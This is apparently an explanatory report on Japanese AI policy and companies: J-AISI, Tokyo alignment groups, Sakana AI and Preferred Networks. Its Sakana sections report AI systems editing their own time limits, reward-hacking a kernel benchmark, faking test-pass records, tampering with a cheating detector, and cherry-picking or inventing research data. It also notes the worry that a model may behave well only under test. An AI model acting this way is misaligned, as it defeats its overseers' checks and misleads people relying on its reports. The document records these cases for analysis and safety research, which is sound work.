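- developing tools and benchmarks that measure models' abilities and risks
- exchanging views on trends in AI and future technology

The list does not include early access to models. In December 2025 a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party urged the government to make J-AISI a body that developers ask to test their models before release, which suggests it was not one yet. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office still treated testing new products from companies with such agreements as a future task. J-AISI signed a memorandum with OpenAI the following month, but there is no public sign that either company gives it models before release.

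Britain's AI Security Institute gets early access to unreleased models. It has priority use of computing power and about 90 technical experts, some of them former OpenAI and Google staff, so a developer that shares a model can expect to learn something from them. J-AISI has had less to offer, and a signed agreement doesn't change that by itself. It therefore makes sense that the Japanese roadmap puts building the testing equipment before evaluating models, even if this is slow.

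Even Britain's early access to American models depends on decisions made in Washington. In September 2026 reports emerged that the White House had restricted this access, and in October Britain's AI minister confirmed that the country would keep it, as Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models* reports. If access can be in doubt for the best-equipped institute outside the United States, Japan would be unwise to base its plans on a promise of early access from American companies. Testing models quickly after release, as J-AISI has begun to do, is a useful fallback.

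### The alignment groups

Tokyo also has a small community that worries people might build an AI system more capable than themselves and lose control of it, a risk J-AISI's guides barely cover. The community's members work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

Much of this community met at the Japan AI Alignment Conference in Tokyo on 11 and 12 March 2023, days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Araya, a Tokyo neuroscience and AI company, and Conjecture, a London alignment start-up, organised it with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for work on catastrophic risks. The organisers expected about 50 people, including some from the University of Tokyo, RIKEN and OpenAI. They wanted to explain the control problem to Japanese researchers and let Western researchers hear ideas from Japan.

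Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, gave the opening talk. Ryota Kanai, who runs Araya, then interviewed Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds much work on AI risk. The rest of the conference consisted of small workshops on research directions. The meeting lasted two days and probably had little effect by itself, but several of the people involved went on to build something more permanent.

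The AI Alignment Network, or ALIGN, began later in 2023 as a non-profit association. It aims to connect Japanese researchers with alignment research abroad and to get more people in Japan working on the subject. Its leaders include Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, and Koichi Takahashi of RIKEN. Its main public work has been a series of online seminars, many with foreign researchers.

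AI Safety Tokyo is more informal. It is a study group that discusses papers and has published write-ups of its sessions. In April 2024 it helped hold a free conference on technical AI safety in Tokyo with Noeon Research, a local start-up. A study group is cheap to run and can bring in people whose employers wouldn't send them to a conference, but it depends heavily on whoever organises its meetings.

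The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative is the oldest of the three groups. Yamakawa has led it since its founding in 2015, and Yutaka Matsuo has served as a vice-chair. It set out to build human-like general intelligence by copying the way the brain combines parts with different jobs, and did not start as a safety group. Its members have published descriptions of brain circuits that programmers can use as designs, and have run programming contests. They hope that a machine organised like a brain will be easier for people to understand, and that open development will keep any one company from monopolising the technology.

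All three groups are tiny compared with J-AISI, let alone a commercial laboratory. They rely on volunteers, supporters and occasional grants, and it is unclear how much of their work continued in 2026.

### Yamakawa on living with superintelligence

Yamakawa's own views are more unusual than his organisation's. Much alignment research aims to keep advanced AI under human control, but he thinks that control may well fail in the long run and that somebody should study what would happen after that.

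In *Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society* (2019), he considered a large group of AI agents, each adapting to its own surroundings. Their local aims would sometimes clash even if they shared a final goal. He argued that they could still keep the peace if each could trust that the others' aims were acceptable to the whole group. Humans struggle to establish this trust because they can't inspect one another's intentions and tend to favour people like themselves. Computer-based agents could use a common system to manage and check their goals. He hoped such a society of machines might one day help keep the peace among humans.

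The shared goal is the weak point, because a system that lets machines check one another's aims makes them better at cooperating, which is harmful to humans if the aims are bad. Yamakawa acknowledged that people would first have to agree on a minimum set of common values, and the paper did not settle how they might do so.

In 2024 he proposed a research field he calls post-singularity symbiosis. Researchers would assume that a superintelligence has become more powerful than humanity and study how people could survive and live well. The field's three parts would cover how such a system might behave, how to influence it towards goals compatible with human welfare, and how to help people adapt.

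One objection is that this amounts to planning for failure. A superintelligence that people cannot control has no obvious reason to accept their guidance, and work on coexistence takes time away from preventing the problem. Yamakawa presents the work as a precaution to pursue alongside attempts at control. That's a fair answer for a few researchers, but a much weaker one for a government, because it can still decide what companies may build.

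### Two meanings of safety

J-AISI defines AI safety as a state in which people maintain safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency to reduce AI's risks to society. The definition includes physical, psychological and economic harm. Loss of control could fit under "physical", but neither the definition nor the ten headings mention it.

J-AISI's purpose is part of the reason. *AISIの活動紹介* (村上, 2026) describes that purpose as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. J-AISI's recruitment guide, *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025), describes safety as the foundation that lets people use and build AI with confidence. On this view, an AI system so restricted that nobody uses it is a failure, and the companies that tested J-AISI's tool made the same point. There is also the practical argument that an office of 30 people has to choose its priorities, and that leaks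 and biased answers already happen and a company can measure them.

The alignment groups start from the worst case, a system that escapes human control. A bank can replace a biased chatbot, but people may get no second chance with such a system. Research may take many years, so waiting until the danger is obvious could mean starting too late. The groups also doubt that testing a system's answers is enough, since a capable system might recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

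The disagreement largely depends on whether good behaviour in tests reliably predicts good behaviour in use. If it does, J-AISI can extend its present methods to stronger models. Otherwise, more test questions will not help much, and somebody has to examine how models work inside. The companies on J-AISI's task force raised the possibility of such tests, but noted that they would be difficult and expensive.

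The gap between the two sides has narrowed in 2026. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Cabinet Office set up its working group on the AI Act partly out of fear that a highly capable model could behave unexpectedly and endanger lives. The alignment groups had been raising a similar concern since 2023. Both sides would also be interested in deliberate malfunctions, which J-AISI was not testing for in April.

Britain offers one way to combine security work with research on keeping AI under human control. Its institute dropped "safety" from its name in February 2025 to concentrate on security, but that July it and its Canadian counterpart announced a fund of about 3 billion yen for control research. J-AISI's 8.8 billion yen budget includes no comparable fund. A small grant programme would need few new staff, and Tokyo already has people who could apply.

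## Sakana AI and Preferred Networks

Sakana AI and Preferred Networks, both based in Tokyo, have taken nearly opposite approaches to building AI in a country with less computing power than the United States or China. Sakana AI became known for getting more out of models other companies had trained, while Preferred Networks designs its own chips and trains its own models.

David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito founded Sakana AI in 2023. Ha, the chief executive, and Jones had been researchers at Google, where Jones co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Ito is a former diplomat who had worked for the online marketplace Mercari and the image-generation company Stability AI, and he sits on the metropolitan AI strategy council. Within a year investors valued the company at more than $1 billion.

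*Sakana* is Japanese for fish, and the name reflects the founders' idea that intelligence belongs to a group, like a school of fish, rather than to any one member. In an early project from March 2024, the company's software merged the weights of existing open models in many different ways, kept the mixtures that scored best and mixed those again. One result was a small model that could do mathematics in Japanese, made by merging a Japanese language model with models trained for mathematics in English. Merging takes little computing power because it requires no training, but merged models depend on other companies' free releases, as ELYZA's adapted models do.

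At a symposium in October 2026, Sakana announced that it would start making foundation models. Ha called them one of the fastest-depreciating financial assets in history at the same event, according to Sakana AI (2026), and that depreciation is a good reason for a small company to avoid making them.

### How The AI Scientist writes a paper

Sakana's best-known work is The AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning research and writes it up. The company built it with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe a first version that starts from a small working experiment supplied by a person, such as a program that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare in a few minutes. It then works through five steps:

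1. **Idea.** A language model proposes research ideas, each with a plan and its own scores for interest, novelty and feasibility. It searches a database of papers and drops ideas that look too familiar.
2. **Code.** A coding assistant edits the starting program to test the idea. If the program crashes or runs for too long, the assistant gets the error message and up to four more attempts.
3. **Experiment.** After each run the system writes notes, as in a laboratory journal, and plans the next run. It does this up to five times and then draws charts.
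4. **Paper.** It fills in a blank conference template section by section from its notes, and searches for references.
5. **Review.** A separate program, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, scores the paper under the guidelines of a leading conference and recommends accepting or rejecting it.

Each paper cost less than $15. The team checked the automated reviewer against real decisions on 500 conference papers, and it was right 65% of the time after adjusting for the larger number of rejections. Human reviewers scored 66% in an earlier experiment, not far above the 50% expected from chance. The automated reviewer was also more lenient, accepting 31% of the papers it should have rejected, compared with 17% for people.

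### One success in three submissions

The second version writes its own starting program and explores many variations of an experiment at once, continuing from the most promising. In 2025 Sakana submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones.

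One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, above the average acceptance threshold. The other two fell short. Sakana withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed beforehand. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers never gave the paper a final review and could in theory have rejected it. *Nature* published an account of the whole project in March 2026.

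The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. At the workshop's rate, three ordinary submissions would have produced about two acceptances, so the system did worse than a typical human author. People also helped it by picking the most promising outputs at each stage, though they did not edit the papers. Lu, Lu and colleagues argue in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026) that the same papers would have appeared without this filtering, alongside others and at greater cost. That is true, but somebody would still have had to pick them out, and telling good projects from bad ones is a large part of a scientist's job.

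Sakana's researchers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. One paper credited the LSTM, a famous type of neural network, to the wrong author. Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the LSTM's inventors, became Sakana's chief scientific adviser in September 2026.

### What outside researchers found

The 2024 paper announced "the beginning of a new era in scientific discovery". Six months later, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) reported in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* that they had tested the first version on recommendation software, the kind that suggests films. They gave it two ideas and it added ten. It rated all 12 as novel, although several were well known. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors.

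The other seven produced papers, and four of those contained wrong or invented numbers. Some had missing figures, and one still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The typical paper cited five sources. In an experiment meant to save energy, the system presented a fall in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as a success, although memory use had gone up.

The automated reviewer correctly recommended rejecting all seven papers but missed their most serious faults. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four that a conference had accepted.

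Beel and his colleagues compared the output to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They were still impressed, because each paper cost about $6 and took three and a half hours of human work. They tested one field with one small dataset, so the failure rates might differ elsewhere.

The faults in the second version are harder to see. For *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah invented a puzzle that could not have been in any model's training data and asked the system to choose among 20 test sets. When they showed it the best existing score on each set, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% without the scores. In several runs the system used only part of the data it was given, or made up its own, and the finished paper sometimes did not mention this. It also tended to choose which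 results to report by looking at the final test scores, which makes a method look better than it is.

A reader would struggle to notice these faults in the finished paper. When Luo and colleagues asked a language model to spot them from the paper alone, it was right 51% of the time, about as good as guessing. With the system's logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. They recommend that journals require both the logs and the code, which seems sensible, since software can easily record all of its work.

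This also weakens one of the main claims in the *Nature* article, that the papers improve steadily as the underlying language models improve. The evidence comes from the automated reviewer, which reads only the text. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), a study of a rival system, warns that such reviewers cannot tell whether the reported results match the actual ones. A better language model writes more convincing prose whether or not its experiments are sound. The trend is probably real, since newer models also make fewer coding errors, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

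More recent comparisons give mixed results. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had three AI models mark papers from several systems on a scale of 1 to 5. Two of the models gave every paper from both Sakana versions a 1. But the study ran the Sakana versions on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and used another model to merge three papers into one before marking, which probably lowered the scores. In *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026), a newer system only narrowly beat Sakana's second version, by 52.0 points to 48.2, with a single AI judge.

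### Three failures that Sakana made public

Sakana has been unusually open about its systems misbehaving. The first case involved the original AI Scientist, whose experiments had a time limit. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the system sometimes edited its own scripts to get more running time instead of making its code faster. Sakana's team noticed this, published examples of the altered code, and advised anyone running the system to isolate it more strictly from the rest of the computer. The episode caused no harm, but it showed that a limit is weak if the system can rewrite it.

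The second, more embarrassing case came in February 2025, when Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, the small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). The company claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard software. According to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 401*, an outside user on Twitter examined some of them and found that the results were bogus. The system had found weaknesses in the test that measured it. This is reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

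Sakana confirmed the problem, apologised and tightened its tests, according to an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. That September its researchers published a new benchmark for such programs designed to be harder to exploit. The company deserves credit for the quick correction, but before the announcement it should have doubted a hundredfold gain over software that many experts had tuned for years.

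The third case involved the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with one simple agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, the software picks an agent from an archive and shows it records of its own attempts at programming tasks. The agent proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. A new version that still works joins the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, because a later version may build on it. The language model stays the same, and only the code around it changes, such as the tools for editing files.

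Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements also worked with a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%, which makes it unlikely that the system had only learned the quirks of one model.

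But the agent sometimes produced false records showing that its code had passed tests it had never run, and then relied on those records. The team found this in the logs, asked the system to fix the fault, and scored its attempts. This often worked, but in some cases the system got a perfect score by tampering with the detector for false records. The researchers caught that too, because the archive keeps every change. Sakana AI says in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that more work is needed to prevent such cheating.

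The experiments ran in isolated environments with time limits and human supervision, so the risk was small. The detection method is more worrying because it depended on people reading the changes. That is manageable for 80 agents, but much less so for a system that makes thousands of changes a day.

### A laboratory for self-improvement

Sakana opened a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab in Tokyo in early June 2026, as WinBuzzer's *Sakana AI Opens Lab For Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Sakana wants to train models to act as agents, use them to run The AI Scientist, and have The AI Scientist improve the models.

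The company argues that clever methods can make this possible without enormous data centres, so countries like Japan can take part. Its evidence is mixed. One of its systems solved a hard optimisation problem after only 150 attempts. Another came first in a programming contest with 804 human entrants, but Sakana credits that win partly to "massive" computation. The Darwin Gödel Machine was also expensive to run.

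If Sakana is right, regulators would have a problem, because a method that needs little computation would fall below the European and Californian computation thresholds. Sakana says the work is meant to spread self-improving AI to many countries and institutions. People who worry about losing control of such systems would see that spread as creating more places where things could go wrong.

Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* calls shortcuts around constraints a central engineering problem. The company promises to publish openly, including negative results, and to build verifiable safeguards into its systems from the start. These are good commitments, but they are not a safety framework like those published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such frameworks specify which dangerous abilities to test for and what the company will do if a model has them. Sakana's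 announcement specifies neither and does not refer to a fuller policy elsewhere. J-AISI cannot require such a framework, so Sakana decides whether to adopt one.

### Products, defence and a share listing

Ha divides Japan's AI sovereignty into three parts, and Sakana now has a product or a plan for each. Fugu is for "orchestration" and combines leading models from around the world with Sakana's own to work on a task. It is the closest of the three to the company's founding idea. Namazu is for post-training and adapts models to Japanese values. The company also sells Marlin, a research assistant that produces business strategy reports in hours.

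The third part is pre-training. Sakana announced on 26 October 2026 that it will train a series of language models, provisionally called Sawara, from scratch. It plans to release the first, Sawara Small, in spring 2027 if all goes well. The series puts Sakana in competition with the other Japanese model makers and would make it less dependent on foreign suppliers.

Independence matters more in defence, Sakana's newest line of business. On 27 November it set up a subsidiary, Sakana Defense, run by Ito, to seek orders from the Defence Ministry for AI in drones and in the command systems of the Self-Defence Forces, Japan's military. *Japan's Sakana AI Sets Up Defense-Related Unit* (2026), a Jiji Press report, says Sakana formed a separate company to protect classified information. The ministry wants Japanese-made AI for the command systems, and Sakana's is among the candidates.

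Sakana is also preparing to list its shares in autumn 2027, in Japan and possibly the United States, according to *Sakana AI Eyeing Japan, U.S. IPO in Autumn 2027* (2026). Listing might make Sakana more open, because listed companies have to tell investors about serious risks, but military work will give it reasons to be less open. The self-improvement laboratory's promise to publish negative results would be hard to keep for a system that helps to command troops.

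### Preferred Networks and its chips

Preferred Networks, founded in 2014 and based in Chiyoda ward, is older than Sakana and makes fewer grand announcements. It first became known for Chainer, a free deep learning toolkit, and for its work with manufacturers such as Toyota and the robot maker Fanuc. Unlike most AI developers of its size, it designs its own processors, the MN-Core series, which it began developing with Kobe University.

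A GPU contains thousands of small arithmetic units, but it also devotes space and power to deciding what each group of units does next and to caches, which keep recently used data close by. MN-Core removes most of this hardware. Its units carry out the same instruction at the same time, and software works out in advance where each piece of data must be and when it must move. This leaves more of the chip for arithmetic and wastes less electricity. MN-3, a supercomputer built with first-generation MN-Core chips, topped the world ranking for energy efficiency three times in 2020 and 2021.

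MN-Core needs very good software. GPU hardware can compensate for much of the inefficiency in mediocre code, but on MN-Core bad planning in the software leaves the units idle. MN-Core is also less suited to work that is hard to predict. Nvidia also has the advantage that most of the world's AI programmers already write for its chips.

The second generation, MN-Core 2, can perform about 393 trillion operations a second at the low precision common in AI, and 12 trillion at the high precision that scientific simulations need. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, reaches about 990 trillion at low precision, so MN-Core 2 has to compete on efficiency and price rather than speed. Preferred Networks has also been developing the MN-Core L1000, a chip for running language models that stacks memory directly on the processor. Generating text requires repeatedly fetching the model's weights from memory, so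 faster memory can help more than faster arithmetic.

### PLaMo

Preferred Networks calls its language models PLaMo. In 2024, with state support, it trained the 100-billion-parameter PLaMo-100B from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. In the company's tests, the model was competitive with GPT-4 on Japanese tasks. An 8-billion-parameter version of its successor did about as well, partly because artificial training text made up for the shortage of good Japanese data. The company trained PLaMo-100B on Nvidia GPUs, so its chip and model businesses are less closely connected than they might appear.

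Preferred Networks released its latest model, PLaMo 3.1 Prime, on 27 October 2026, four months after version 3.0. It builds on a model the company pre-trained with NICT, the national communications research institute. The largest open model from that joint work, released in November 2025, has 31 billion parameters. According to Preferred Networks, version 3.0 refused to answer questions about improper acts, while 3.1 explains what is wrong with the question's premise. This is more useful to somebody who asked in good faith.

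In December 2025 the Digital Agency added the company's PLaMo translation model to GENAI, the national government's AI platform. A Japanese developer is well suited to translating official documents, because small errors of tone or legal meaning matter and officials may not want to send drafts abroad.

### Testing AI with fresh questions

On 14 October 2026 Preferred Networks, NICT and the cloud company Sakura Internet announced that they would put a new kind of AI safety test into practical use. Most tests use a fixed list of questions, so a developer can train a model to answer those particular questions. The new platform continually generates new ones, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026).

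NICT has working prototypes of two parts. WISDOM-AR writes risky requests, sends them to a model and judges whether the answers are abusive or could help someone commit a crime. In one example, a publicly available model wrote a message that could be used for investment fraud, and WISDOM-AR flagged the possible financial harm. WISDOM-CE compares a model's statements with a large collection of web pages to find errors. It found that a foreign model had contradicted the plot of *Momotaro*, a folk tale in which a dog joins the hero on his journey to an island of ogres.

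The platform will also produce training data to correct the faults it finds. NICT develops the technology and has built a 200-billion-parameter model for it. Preferred Networks will contribute future versions of PLaMo. Starting in the financial year that begins in April 2027, Sakura aims to run the platform on the Japanese and foreign models it already hosts.

Checking against the web should work well for folk tales, which many pages retell similarly. It will work less well where the web is wrong or has little information, and a model could lose marks for correctly contradicting a popular mistake. The two prototypes also examine only what a model writes, so they miss much of what can go wrong when an AI agent takes actions.

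Independence is a bigger concern. NICT helped make the model behind PLaMo 3.1 Prime and supported its safety evaluation, and future PLaMo models will become part of the platform that evaluates PLaMo's competitors. This could skew the results even if nobody cheats, because a model may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. It would help if an outside group checked a sample of the verdicts, and J-AISI would be an obvious candidate if it had the staff.

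The communications ministry has asked for about 46 billion yen for the platform in the 2027 financial year, more than five times the sum set aside to strengthen J-AISI. The finance ministry may cut the request. The three partners have not yet said which models they will test, how often, or how much of the results they will publish.
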